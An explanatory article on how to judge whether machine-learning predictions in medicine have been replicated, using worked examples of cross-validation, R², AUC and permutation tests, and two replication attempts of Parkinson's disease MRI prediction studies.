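# When a machine-learning prediction result counts as replicated despite different cohorts, preprocessing and features

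## Predictive models, their scores, and what replication means

A predictive model in medicine is a rule that a computer works out from data on past patients. Doctors can apply it to what they know about a new patient to estimate something they do not know, such as a diagnosis or how severe a disease will be in a year. Researchers publish these models with a score for how close the estimates came. When other researchers repeat the work, they rarely have the same patients, data processing and input variables, and they rarely get the same score. Scientists disagree about when such a repeat confirms the original result, partly because they use the same words for different tests.

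### Training and testing

Every prediction study starts with a cohort, the set of people whose data train and test the model. For each person, the researchers know the outcome and several features, the input variables the model uses to predict it. A feature can be age, a clinical rating or the average activity in a brain region. Features from a scan can be computed only after preprocessing, which turns raw images into usable data, for example by correcting for head movement or aligning every brain to one template. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the outcomes of the training patients. A workflow is the complete set of choices, from cohort to evaluation.

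*Advances in Using MRI to Estimate the Risk of Future Outcomes in Mental Health* (Solanes and Radua, 2022) describes the risk of overfitting, in which a model fits random details of the training data and then predicts poorly on new data. Because a good fit to the training patients is weak evidence of how well a model will predict for others, researchers should score it only on people whose data were not used to build it.

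This example uses five invented patients. The only feature is a brain scan measurement, and the outcome is a severity score one year later, where higher means worse.

| Patient | Scan measurement | True score | Prediction, line through all five | Prediction, line through the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 34 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 30 | 40 | 42.5 |
| C | 1 | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 50 | 52 | 55 |
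| E | 4 | 60 | 46 | 40 |

The best straight line through all five patients is score = 22 + 6 × measurement. It predicts passably, but it was fitted using every patient's true score. The last column comes from leave-one-out cross-validation. The researcher sets A aside, fits the line to B, C, D and E, predicts A's score, and then does the same for each of the others. Leaving out C makes the biggest difference. The line through the other four is twice as steep, and the prediction for C drops from 28 to 10, while C's true score is 40.

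For a least-squares line, the error on a left-out patient exactly equals the ordinary error divided by one minus that patient's leverage, which grows the further the patient's features are from everyone else's. Patient C has a leverage of 0.6, so an ordinary error of 12 becomes 12/0.4 = 30. Tipton (2026) builds a theory of expected scores on this shortcut in *Designing for Prediction*.

In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the cohort into k groups and leave out one group at a time. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, in which each group is a single participant. With five or ten groups, the result depends somewhat on the random division, which leave-one-out avoids.

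Most studies must also choose between several models or settings. Bracher-Smith and Escott-Price (2025), in *Decoding the genomic symphony*, point out that researchers often use the same cross-validation rounds to pick the best model and to score it, which inflates the score. Nested cross-validation avoids this by using an inner loop to pick the model and an outer loop to score it. Suppose the choice is between the straight line and simply predicting the average. With C set aside, an inner leave-one-out round among A, B, D and E gives the line a typical error of 17.2 points and the average one of 21.1. The line is therefore chosen, and its prediction for C is off by 30 points, the only one of these errors that counts towards the published score. The study that Germani, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) repeated in *Predicting Parkinson's disease trajectory using clinical and functional MRI features*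 used a typical arrangement, with a ten-fold inner loop inside a leave-one-out outer loop.

Data leakage is any other way that test data get into training. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists several examples, including using test patients' data to select features and putting samples from one person in both the training and test sets.

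### Three scores

Write y for a true outcome, ŷ for the prediction, ȳ for the average outcome and n for the number of patients. The root mean squared error, RMSE, is the typical size of an error in the units of the outcome:

RMSE = √( Σ(y − ŷ)² / n )

R² compares the squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect model has an R² of one, and a model that always predicts the average has an R² of zero. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) explicitly defines the score as a comparison between the model and a baseline that ignores the features.

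AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs a yes-or-no outcome. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + half of the ties) / all pairs

Chance performance is 0.5. If a score above 35 counts as severe, then C, D and E are severe, A and B are mild, and there are six pairs of one severe and one mild case to check.

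| Predictions for the five patients | R² | RMSE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all five | 0.36 | 11.3 | 0.67 |
| Line, leave-one-out | −0.88 | 19.4 | 0.42 |
| Average of the other four | −0.56 | 17.7 | 0.00 |
| True score plus 20 for everyone | −1.00 | 20.0 | 1.00 |

A least-squares line cannot have a negative R² on the patients it was fitted to, because it fits them at least as well as a flat line at their average, which scores zero. On unseen patients, R² can be negative. In the leave-one-out row, the squared errors add up to 1,881, while predicting the average of all five patients would give 1,000, so R² is 1 − 1.88 = −0.88.

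The third row makes the average look a little worse than it should. Leaving out a severe patient lowers the average of the rest, so a model that only predicts this average puts every pair in the wrong order and gets an R² well below zero. With 82 patients, the same effect shrinks R² to only about −0.025. This is one reason researchers estimate the chance level by shuffling the outcomes instead of assuming it.

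In the last row, every prediction is 20 points too high. R² is terrible, but AUC is perfect because it depends only on the order of the predictions. This can happen when a model is used at a hospital whose patients are less ill than those it was trained on. The two scores also disagree in real results, though less sharply. Germani and colleagues report one model with an R² of 0.205 and an AUC of 0.584, and another with a lower R² (0.124) but a higher AUC (0.716).

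Tipton warns that an out-of-sample R² measures how much of a relationship a particular study recovered, so it depends on the number of patients and features as well as on the strength of the relationship. Two studies of the same disease can therefore have different expected scores even if neither is flawed.

### Reproduction and replication

A reproduction repeats a study with the same data source and methods, as nearly as anyone can recover them. A replication uses different but comparable data or methods. Germani and colleagues also define the terms this way, but many authors do not.

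Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces how the two terms acquired conflicting meanings. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same input, and those who follow him use "replicating" for writing new software from the published description. Analytical chemists had long used the terms in nearly the opposite way, with "reproducibility" referring to measurements made by different staff in different laboratories. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) at first followed the experimental scientists' usage, but its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions. A "Results Replicated" badge from April 2020 therefore means that a second team obtained the result using the original authors' materials, while the same badge from June 2020 means that the second team built everything itself.

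Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in their review of the terminology, *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, note that some researchers treat the words as synonyms. Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, are among them. They find the choice of word uninteresting and care about how far a repeat departs from the original. The closest repeat reruns the same code on the same data with the same random seeds and is expected to give identical numbers. A more distant one draws a fresh sample from the same population, or from one with similar ages and scanners. A still more distant one uses patients who have the same disorder but come from other hospitals and differ in background.

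Colliot and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw exact borders between these cases, and a reproduction by Germani and colleagues supports their doubt. Germani and colleagues had the original list of participants, but two of the scans were no longer in the public database, so their reproduction was also, to a small degree, a replication. A repeat on different patients supports the finding more than a rerun does, but a rerun is better at exposing plain errors. Without a rerun, it can be hard to say why a repeat that differs more from the original failed.

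### Three levels of agreement

How closely the results must agree is a separate question from how far the repeat departs from the original. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, distinguishes three things that people call "the result", using the example of a neural network that labels pictures. The outcome is the set of labels, the analysis is the table of error rates, and the interpretation is the conclusion that such networks compete with humans at the task.

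- A repeat agrees in outcome if it gives every picture the same label as before.
- It agrees in analysis if some labels differ, but the same comparison of error rates still puts the network level with people.
- It agrees in interpretation if the researchers measure performance in some other way and still conclude that the network competes with humans.

When a medical prediction is tested on new patients, agreement in outcome can't be checked, because no patient has both an old and a new prediction. Disagreements are therefore about the analysis or the interpretation. If R² falls from 0.30 to 0.12, someone who wants the analysis to agree can object that the score has more than halved, while someone content with the same interpretation can accept that the features still predict the disease. Semmelrock and colleagues loosen the definitions by also accepting an outcome that is "adequately similar"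 and an analysis that is similar. This is sensible, since identical numbers are rare, but they don't specify how much similarity is enough.

### The same recipe or the same model

"The model" is also ambiguous. It can mean the procedure (the features, the algorithm and the method of choosing settings) or the fitted model that the procedure produces, with every parameter fixed. A retrained model is fitted to the new cohort using the original procedure. A frozen model is the original fitted model, applied to new people without refitting.

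In the invented example, the frozen model is the line 22 + 6 × measurement. Suppose the scanner at a second hospital reads two units higher for the same brain. The frozen line predicts scores 12 points too high for everyone there, while a line retrained on that hospital's data adjusts for the shift and predicts as well as before. Conversely, a frozen model trained on a thousand patients may work well on thirty new ones, even though thirty are far too few to retrain it.

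Colliot and colleagues expect a repeat study on statistically similar data to retrain the model as a rule, and to reserve the original trained model for working out what went wrong. Retraining suits most original scores because they come from cross-validation, which evaluates more than one model. Leave-one-out cross-validation with 82 patients, for example, trains 82 slightly different models and produces one score across all of them. Tipton cites work showing that cross-validation comes closer to estimating the average error of the procedure than the error of the specific fitted model. A score obtained by retraining is therefore comparable to the original. Measuring the performance of the frozen model requires an independent test set, as Colliot and colleagues insist, because the original cross-validation did not measure it.

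Reports of failure do not always make clear whether researchers tested the original models unchanged or refitted them to new data. Solanes and Radua recount that published models for predicting psychosis in people at high risk failed or did poorly on a new sample, but their phrase, "applying those published methods to a new sample", could describe either test. Unchanged models may fail only because of a shift between clinics, whereas failure after refitting puts the modelling procedure itself in doubt.

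### Four views of success

On one view, a repeat succeeds if the model again beats the chance level, the score obtained after shuffling the data to break the link between features and outcome. On another, the new score must fall within a tolerance of the old one, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. On a third, the models must rank in the same order, and in particular the new model must still beat a reference model, a simple predictor that may use only clinical variables. On the fourth, the original model must work on new patients without any changes.

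A repeat can easily confirm some of these and not others. Suppose a study reports an R² of 0.30 for a model with brain scans and 0.20 for a reference model without them, and a repeat with retrained models gets 0.12 and 0.15, both above chance. The scan model has beaten chance again, but its score has fallen by 0.18, it now does worse than the reference, and nobody has tested the original model at all. Whether the study "replicated" therefore depends on which claim is meant. Colliot and colleagues accordingly want researchers to state their claims and the limits of those claims precisely. Their example is the claim that a model distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with an accuracy above 80%. If the original accuracy was 91% and the repeat gets 82%, that claim has held up, but the claim that the accuracy is about 91% has not.

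## Two attempts to replicate predictions of Parkinson's disease progression

Parkinson's disease gradually weakens control over movement, at a pace that differs widely between patients. A test that predicted this pace would help doctors plan care and help researchers judge new treatments, but nobody has established one. Many groups have tried to build one by training models on brain scans, often with data from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), a large open database of patients tracked over several years.

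Two teams with some members in common each took a published model built on PPMI data and tried to obtain its score again. Both also used PPMI, but neither could fully rebuild the original cohort. One team's scores were fairly close to the original ones, while the other's were mostly near chance.

### Severity scores from functional MRI

In *Predicting Parkinson's disease trajectory using clinical and neuroimaging baseline measures*, Nguyen, Raval and colleagues (2021) predicted patients' total scores on the MDS-UPDRS, the standard rating scale for Parkinson's disease. Higher scores mean worse symptoms. Each of the 82 patients had a score and a functional MRI scan, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, from the same visit. The models predicted the score at that visit (baseline) and one, two and four years later.

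The team computed two measures from each scan. Regional homogeneity (ReHo) is how closely activity at one point in the brain follows that of its immediate neighbours. The fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations (fALFF) is roughly the share of the signal's variation that is slow. They averaged each measure within the regions of a brain atlas, and tried three atlases, with 135, 197 and 444 regions. They tried four kinds of model: a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small (elastic net), a linear support vector machine, and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and gradient boosting).

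Nguyen and colleagues predicted two measures at four times, which makes eight targets. For each target, they tried four models with three atlases and published only the score of the best of these 12 combinations. Every model also received clinical and demographic information such as age and disease duration, and the models for later years received the baseline MDS-UPDRS score too.

Germani and colleagues at first worked without contacting the original authors, to see how much of the study they could reproduce from the paper and its public code. Their search of PPMI returned 102 patients, while the original study had 82. The original authors then supplied their list of patients and baseline visits, and two of them became co-authors of the replication attempt. All 82 patients were among the 102, but four had a different visit from the one used in the original study. The follow-up cohorts were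 harder to recover because the list gave only the patients for later years, not their exact visits.

| Patients with a severity score | Original study | Found from the published description | Matched to the authors' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82 | 102 | 82 |
| Year 1 | 53 | 67 | 51 |
| Year 2 | 45 | 61 | 41 |
| Year 4 | 33 | 46 | 30 |

The matched cohorts lack nine follow-up scores. For eight of these, Germani and colleagues found a rating from about the right date, but the database did not list it as made on medication, which the published description required. The original cohort may therefore have included a few ratings that did not fit its own description. The reported baseline severity of the Year 4 patients also differed by more than three missing people would suggest, averaging 26.1 points instead of 34.9.

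Germani and colleagues used the matched cohorts for their main repeat. They had to guess several image-processing steps and build their own version of one atlas. They then trained all 12 combinations for each target. They proposed two criteria for success. The first requires R² to exceed zero and the chance level, which they estimated from 1,000 shuffles. The second requires R² to be above zero and within 0.15 of the original value. They chose 0.15 because the lowest R² in the original study was 0.152, so a larger drop could bring a result down to chance.

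### Three ways to pick a winner

With 12 combinations per target, the repeated score depends on how the researchers choose among them. Germani and colleagues report three versions.

- **Best of 12.** They score every combination by leave-one-out cross-validation and report the highest R². They derived this procedure from the original authors' code.
- **Nested choice.** They choose the combination by nested cross-validation, the procedure that Nguyen and colleagues described in their paper.
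- **Original combination.** They skip the choice and use the model type and atlas that won in the original study. They still retrain the model on the new cohort, so this doesn't test a frozen model.

| Target | Original R² | Best of 12 | Nested choice | Original combination | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, fALFF | 0.242 | 0.205 | 0.049 | −0.039 | −0.041 |
| Baseline, ReHo | 0.304 | 0.124 | −0.164 | −0.102 | −0.036 |
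| Year 1, fALFF | 0.558 | 0.717 | 0.569 | 0.453 | −0.079 |
| Year 1, ReHo | 0.453 | 0.535 | 0.483 | 0.535 | −0.077 |
| Year 2, fALFF | 0.463 | 0.529 | 0.478 | 0.529 | −0.101 |
| Year 2, ReHo | 0.471 | 0.344 | 0.272 | 0.344 | −0.094 |
| Year 4, fALFF | 0.152 | 0.411 | 0.242 | −0.134 | −0.129 |
| Year 4, ReHo | 0.255 | 0.312 | −0.044 | −0.230 | −0.141 |

These numbers give the following verdicts.

| Target | Best of 12 beats zero and chance | Best of 12 within 0.15 of original | Same combination wins | Nested choice above zero | Original combination above zero |
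|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, fALFF | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Baseline, ReHo | yes | no (lower) | no | no | no |
| Year 1, fALFF | yes | no (higher) | no | yes | yes |
| Year 1, ReHo | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Year 2, fALFF | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Year 2, ReHo | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Year 4, fALFF | yes | no (higher) | no | yes | no |
| Year 4, ReHo | yes | yes | no | no | no |
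| **Passed** | **8 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **3 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

The same repeat can pass on all eight targets or on only three, depending on the question. In two of the three misses in the second column, the new score was too high. Someone who only wants to know whether the models predict at least about as well as Nguyen and colleagues reported would therefore count seven successes. The one failure would be ReHo at baseline, where the typical error rose from 13.4 to 15.0 points on the severity scale. Predicting the average for every patient would have given an error of about 16.

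The best-of-12 column overstates performance because it uses the same predictions to pick the best model and to score it. Of the 96 models they trained, 65 had an R² above zero, so most targets had several failed models to discard. Switching to the nested choice lowers R² by 0.16 on average across the eight targets, which is slightly more than the whole tolerance.

It is not obvious which column is the fair comparison. If the original scores came from the procedure in the code, the best of 12 is comparable to them, though both are optimistic. The nested choice better indicates how well the procedure would predict for new patients. Germani and colleagues write that the nested choice gave lower results than the original at all time points, but in their table its results are higher for four of the eight targets, including both at Year 1.

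The choice of column matters little at Years 1 and 2, where all four targets have an R² of at least 0.27 in every column. It matters a great deal at baseline and Year 4, where the original combination never has an R² above zero and the nested choice has one only with fALFF. Runs with some inputs removed suggest that the predictions for Years 1 and 2 depended more on the baseline severity score than on the scans.

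Germani and colleagues also did a partial reproduction, using ReHo and fALFF maps that the original authors had computed from the PPMI scans. The original authors could share these maps but not the scans. Using the maps removes most of the differences in patients and image processing, leaving mainly differences in software versions, random steps of the training and clinical data that PPMI may have updated since. The scores were very close to the original ones, except at Year 4, where they were higher. This is good evidence that Germani and colleagues had understood the model training correctly. It also suggests that the shortfall with ReHo at baseline came from the rebuilt scan features or the changed visits, not from the training code.

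They conclude that one could call the replication successful by their two criteria. This seems right for Years 1 and 2, where the only miss was a score that was too high. For baseline and Year 4, the conclusion depends on reporting the best of 12 results, and there is little evidence that these models would predict anything for new patients. Nguyen and colleagues had also tested their models on a second database, but results from it were available only for Year 1, where R² was again above 0.5.

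### Disease stage from white matter

Shu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the progression of Parkinson's disease using conventional MRI and machine learning*, predicted whether a patient would be at a higher stage of Parkinson's disease on the five-stage Hoehn and Yahr scale after three years. They compared 72 PPMI patients who had moved up with 72 who had stayed at the same stage, matching the groups by age, sex and starting stage.

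They marked out the white matter, the tissue that connects brain regions, on ordinary structural scans and computed 378 radiomic features from it. Most of these measure image texture, such as how strongly the brightness of neighbouring points is correlated. They used the seven most useful features to train a support vector machine, which separates the two groups with a boundary. It reached an AUC of 0.795, and adding clinical features raised this to 0.836.

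In the bioRxiv preprint *Predicting Parkinson's disease progression using MRI-based white matter radiomic biomarker*, Arafe, Bhagwat and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat the scan-only result. They had trouble at every step, starting with finding matching patients. All the original scans came from one scanner model, the Siemens Verio. When they searched PPMI for that model and applied the other published criteria, they found only 12 patients for each group.

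They suspect that PPMI had changed its labels or its search tool since the original study. For example, about 800 scans of the right type were labeled as a different type. Accepting scans from any Siemens scanner brought them back to 72 patients per group, but 40 in each group started at stage 2, compared with 25 in the original.

The outcome measure was also unreliable. Parkinson's medication eases symptoms, so a patient's rating can depend on whether the medication is working at the time. Of the 144 patients, 96 were in different medication states at their first and second ratings. Some of the apparent progression may therefore reflect dose timing, which a brain scan taken three years earlier could not predict. Shu and colleagues did not report their patients' medication states, so it is unclear whether their cohort had the same problem.

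The features also differed. The original team corrected the white matter outlines by hand and used software from GE Healthcare that isn't publicly available. Arafe and colleagues checked the outlines by eye, excluded bad ones, and used a free program, PyRadiomics. PyRadiomics had no exact equivalents of the seven original features, so they used the five closest matches.

For the closest repeat, the replication team trained on 100 patients and tested on 44, as in the original. They chose the model whose AUC varied least across 100 random samples of the training patients, following the original procedure as well as they could reconstruct it. This was a decision tree with a single split on one feature. Its AUC averaged 0.473 during selection and was 0.523 on the test patients. Choosing the model with the steadiest AUC doesn't guarantee a high AUC, and none of the four kinds of model averaged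 more than 0.501. The support vector machine, which the original study selected, averaged 0.456.

Arafe and colleagues then tried variations, using a more common form of cross-validation. They tested every combination of three cohorts of 144 patients, three sets of features and four kinds of model, for a total of 36 configurations. The table gives the AUC of each configuration on its test patients. Nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar training patients, and naive Bayes treats the features as independent pieces of evidence.

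| Scanners accepted | Features | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any Siemens | Five matched | 0.540 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.472 |
| Any Siemens | Seven newly chosen | 0.590 | 0.433 | 0.536 | 0.437 |
| Any Siemens | Volumes of brain regions | 0.600 | 0.533 | 0.498 | 0.434 |
| Any manufacturer | Five matched | 0.629 | 0.486 | 0.536 | 0.609 |
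| Any manufacturer | Seven newly chosen | 0.354 | 0.524 | 0.579 | 0.557 |
| Any manufacturer | Volumes of brain regions | 0.513 | 0.379 | 0.453 | 0.248 |
| Any manufacturer and field strength | Five matched | 0.420 | 0.521 | 0.652 | 0.484 |
| Any manufacturer and field strength | Seven newly chosen | 0.634 | **0.685** | 0.626 | 0.416 |
| Any manufacturer and field strength | Volumes of brain regions | 0.374 | 0.561 | 0.652 | 0.444 |

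### Opposite verdicts from the same numbers

Several models beat chance using methods adapted from the original study, and Arafe and colleagues write that, by that standard, "we could conclude that the replication experiment was successful". But even the best AUC, 0.685, was well below the original 0.795, so they also conclude that they neither reproduced nor replicated the original performance. Unlike Germani and colleagues, they did not set a tolerance, but one would hardly matter for the closest repeat, which fell short by 0.27 and was barely above chance.

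The evidence for the favourable verdict is weak. The 36 AUCs average 0.51, and 19 are above 0.5, about as many as chance would give. Arafe and colleagues write that most were below chance, but their own table shows otherwise. The lowest value, 0.248, is further from 0.5 than the highest.

A rough calculation shows how little the best value means. For a useless model tested on m patients who progressed and n who did not, the standard deviation of the AUC is

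√( (m + n + 1) / (12mn) )

With 22 patients in each group, the standard deviation of a useless model's AUC is about 0.09. The best of 36 independent useless models would then have an AUC of about 0.69 on average, almost exactly the 0.685 that Arafe and colleagues found. Their configurations share patients and features, so they are not independent and the expected best is somewhat lower, but 0.685 is still unsurprising. Arafe and colleagues themselves consider a fluke equally plausible.

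The winning configuration also had little in common with the original study. It used a decision tree instead of a support vector machine, newly chosen features that included none of the original seven, and scans from any manufacturer at any field strength. Even if its score were real, it would mainly support the general idea that white matter texture is related to progression, and would provide little evidence for the model that Shu and colleagues published.

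The unfavourable verdict is better supported, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Arafe and colleagues think small samples made both the original score and their own unreliable, and that the original test patients may have happened to suit the model. Data leakage could also have inflated the original AUC, though they have no direct evidence of it. After they sent a draft to the original study's senior author, the two sides' discussion identified possible reasons for the different results: undocumented differences in the cohort, the feature software and the model fitting, whose effects were made worse by the small sample.

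Arafe and colleagues could not separate these causes because they had neither the original code nor the original feature software, so any of the steps could account for the gap. Germani and colleagues, however, could start from the original scan measures and check the later steps in isolation.

### The LivingPark project

The study by Arafe and colleagues is part of a project to replicate 11 structural MRI findings about Parkinson's disease from a 2021 survey in *JAMA Neurology*. The Michael J. Fox Foundation for Parkinson's Research paid for the work, and the software appears under the name LivingPark. Germani and colleagues describe their study, which shares several authors and much of this software with the first, as the first in the larger effort to look at functional MRI.

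Sokołowski, Bhagwat and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate another of the 11 in *Longitudinal brain structure changes in Parkinson's disease*. Their study compared groups rather than making predictions, but it had similar problems. The original study, by Hanganu and colleagues (2014), reported that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, thins faster in Parkinson's patients with mild cognitive impairment than in other patients or healthy people. It had 17 patients with this impairment. PPMI had 20 with two scans, but only 10 met the remaining criteria, mostly because the others had not been rated while off medication.

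Sokołowski and colleagues again found faster thinning in the impaired patients than in the other patients, including in two of the regions from the original study, the right temporal lobe and the insula. But in several regions, healthy people's cortex thinned faster than the impaired patients', the reverse of the original finding. The original study had also linked volume loss in certain deeper structures to impairment and to falling cognitive scores, and Sokołowski and colleagues found neither link. They call this a partial replication. That is fair as a count of findings, but the reversed comparison with healthy people is a more serious disagreement than failing to find an effect, because it contradicts the claim that the impaired patients lose cortex unusually fast.

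All three teams published their analyses as notebooks, documents that combine text with runnable code. PPMI does not allow others to redistribute its data, so the notebooks download the data directly from its database, and anyone with a PPMI account can run them. Rerunning a notebook may not select the same patients, because PPMI adds and removes scans over time and offers no way to search the database as it stood on an earlier date. Germani and colleagues and Arafe and colleagues both urge PPMI to keep numbered versions of the database for this reason.

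## The view that beating chance again is enough

Germani and colleagues made beating chance the first of their two criteria for success, and Arafe and colleagues could call their replication successful only by this standard. There is a good case for it, because a study of 82 patients is too small to measure an R² of 0.30 precisely. Its more basic finding is that the features predict the outcome better than chance. If a second team also beats chance in other patients, using other software, the original finding was probably not a fluke of one dataset.

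Scores from different cohorts are also hard to compare. R² depends on the number of patients and features, as Tipton pointed out, and on how widely the outcome varies. A repeat with an R² of 0.12 may be about as good as an original with 0.30, or much worse, and one can't tell which from the two numbers alone. Researchers can, however, measure chance performance separately in each cohort. The shuffled data have the same patients and the same range of severity as the real data, so nobody has to compare scores across cohorts or decide how close the scores must be.

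### How a permutation test works

A permutation test estimates how well a workflow would score if its features had no link with the outcome.

1. Run the complete workflow on the real data and record the score.
2. Shuffle the outcomes. Each patient keeps their own scan and clinical record but receives another patient's outcome.
3. Run the complete workflow again from the beginning and record the new score. Any success is now luck.
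4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, often 1,000.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as the real data.

If b of B shuffles did so, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, so p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

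The shuffling must match how the data were collected. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) examines studies that collect thousands of recordings from a few dozen people. In simulations with no real effect, tests that treated each recording as an independent case found an effect 70–80% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. All of one person's recordings must therefore receive the same shuffled outcome. If patients come from several hospitals, researchers should shuffle within each hospital. Otherwise, a model that only recognises the hospital with the sickest patients can beat chance.

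A score that looks better than chance may still be due to chance. Alve also tried to identify 7 students with high depression scores among 38, using data from their phones. The AUC was 0.636, but 9 of 57 shuffles gave an AUC at least that high (p = 0.17), and one gave 0.908.

### Why chance lies below zero

As in the five-patient example, the average of the training patients shifts whenever patients are left out, so even a model that only predicts this average has an R² below zero. Its expected R² is

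1 − [n / (n − 1)] × (1 + 1/t)

where n is the number of patients in the cohort and t is the number used for training each time.

Most models with no predictive value also do worse than predicting the average, because they fit accidental patterns in the training data. Their predictions then vary between patients in ways unrelated to the outcome, which adds to the squared error. If the variance of these predictions is a tenth of the outcome's variance, R² falls by another 0.1.

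Both effects are stronger in small cohorts. Germani and colleagues estimated chance with five-fold cross-validation, which trains on about 80% of the patients each time. The table compares their chance levels with the formula's values for a model that always predicts the average.

| Time | Patients | Predicting the average | Chance level, fALFF | Chance level, ReHo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82 | −0.028 | −0.041 | −0.036 |
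| Year 1 | 51 | −0.045 | −0.079 | −0.077 |
| Year 2 | 41 | −0.056 | −0.101 | −0.094 |
| Year 4 | 30 | −0.078 | −0.129 | −0.141 |

The shifting average explains more than half of each shortfall, and overfitting probably explains most of the rest.

The chance level here is easy to beat. In leave-one-out cross-validation on the 41 patients at Year 2, a model that ignored every feature and predicted the average would have an R² of −0.051, which is above the chance level of −0.101. Germani and colleagues sensibly required R² to be above zero as well.

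This model would also fail a full permutation test, because it would score −0.051 in every shuffle, giving a p-value of 1. But Germani and colleagues report no p-value, only a single chance level for each target, which is apparently the average over the shuffles. Useless models beat that average about half the time, so exceeding it is much weaker evidence than a small p-value.

### The best of many tries

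A larger problem is that the reported score was the best of 12 combinations of model and atlas, while the chance level it was compared with came from one fixed combination, elastic net with the 135-region atlas. Even if all 12 had no predictive power, the best of them would tend to beat the chance level of any one.

For fALFF at baseline, the median R² of the 12 combinations was −0.03, close to the chance level of −0.041, and the reported 0.205 was the highest. For ReHo at Year 4, the best combination reached 0.312 and the second best only 0.09. Choosing the best combination could account for much of either result. It cannot explain the result for fALFF at Year 1, where the median was 0.50 and even the worst combination reached 0.185.

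Arafe and colleagues also ran a search, and the best AUC among their 36 configurations was 0.685. If their 44 test patients were split evenly between the two classes, the standard error of a useless model's AUC is 0.088, so 0.685 is 2.1 standard errors above 0.5. A single useless model would do that well only about 2% of the time, so the result would look statistically significant on its own, but the best of 36 useless models would do that well more often.

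| Independent useless models | Expected best AUC | Probability that the best reaches 0.685 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 16% |
| 36 | 0.69 | 48% |

The last row treats the AUC of a useless model as approximately normal, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.088. The highest of 36 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.12 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 0.5 + 2.12 × 0.088 = 0.69. Each draw has a 0.982 probability of falling below 0.685, so the probability that all 36 do is 0.982³⁶, or about 52%. The best of 36 would have to reach about 0.76 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

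The calculation assumes an even split and independent models. The split hardly matters, since 18 patients in one group and 26 in the other would raise the standard error only to 0.090. Independence matters more, because the 36 configurations overlap and so amount to fewer than 36 separate tries. The effective number is unknown, but even with only ten, a best AUC of 0.685 or more would turn up by chance about one time in six. The spread of the scores also fits chance performance, since the standard deviation of all 36 AUCs is 0.10, not much more than the 0.088 that useless models would produce.

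### Repeating the whole search

Researchers can fix this by including the search in step 3 of the permutation test. After each shuffle, they run every candidate again, choose the winner by the same rule, and record its score. They then compare the winner's score on the real data with the winning scores from the shuffled data.

Alve tested this on simulated data from 40 participants, with eight candidate workflows and no real effect. The test gave a false positive in 24% of simulations when the shuffling began only after the winner was chosen, compared with 4% when every shuffle repeated the whole search. These rates are rough because they come from only about 25 simulations. But leaving out the search should produce even more false positives for the best of 12, because that winner is chosen using the same predictions that supply its score, whereas Alve chose the winner using separate validation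 data.

Every step that uses the outcomes should be repeated after each shuffle of the outcomes, including steps that are easy to overlook. For example, researchers often divide patients into cross-validation groups with similar shares of ill people. Alve at first kept the groups made from the real outcomes while shuffling, which lowered the average chance AUC to 0.471 and made the real score look better than it should. Making new groups after each shuffle brought the average back to about 0.5.

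With the remedy, Arafe and colleagues would also not need to assume that their 36 configurations are independent. Running all of them on the same shuffled outcomes would give a best score from tries that overlap as much as the real ones did.

Repeating Germani and colleagues' best-of-12 search on 82 patients for each of 1,000 shuffles would take about a million rounds of training per baseline target, each with its own tuning. The computing time may be why they used one combination and five-fold cross-validation. Fewer shuffles can be enough, though. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) describes 200 shuffles, each with the entire nested cross-validation and tuning, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/201, or about 0.005.

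Shuffling cannot account for choices researchers made informally after seeing earlier results. Alve notes that only a plan registered in advance, or a cohort nobody has used yet, deals with those choices.

### Better than what?

Even a perfect permutation test doesn't show which features a model needs to beat chance. Shuffling the outcomes breaks their link with every feature at once, so any one feature could be enough.

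Germani and colleagues retrained their models with four changed sets of inputs:

- without the side of the body on which symptoms were worse, a variable that PPMI had since withdrawn;
- without the baseline MDS-UPDRS score;
- without any scan features;
- with scan features only.

At Years 1 and 2, removing the baseline score lowered the average R² of the 12 combinations by more than 0.2, as did using scans alone. Germani and colleagues mention no such loss from removing the scans. They conclude that clinical and demographic features, especially the baseline score, seemed to account for most of the performance in those years. The baseline score was also the most important feature in the follow-up models.

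But the best of the 12 combinations beat chance in all four runs, at every time point. By this criterion, the replication succeeds whether the models use the scans with other data, the scans alone or no scans, so beating chance is a poor test of whether the scans matter.

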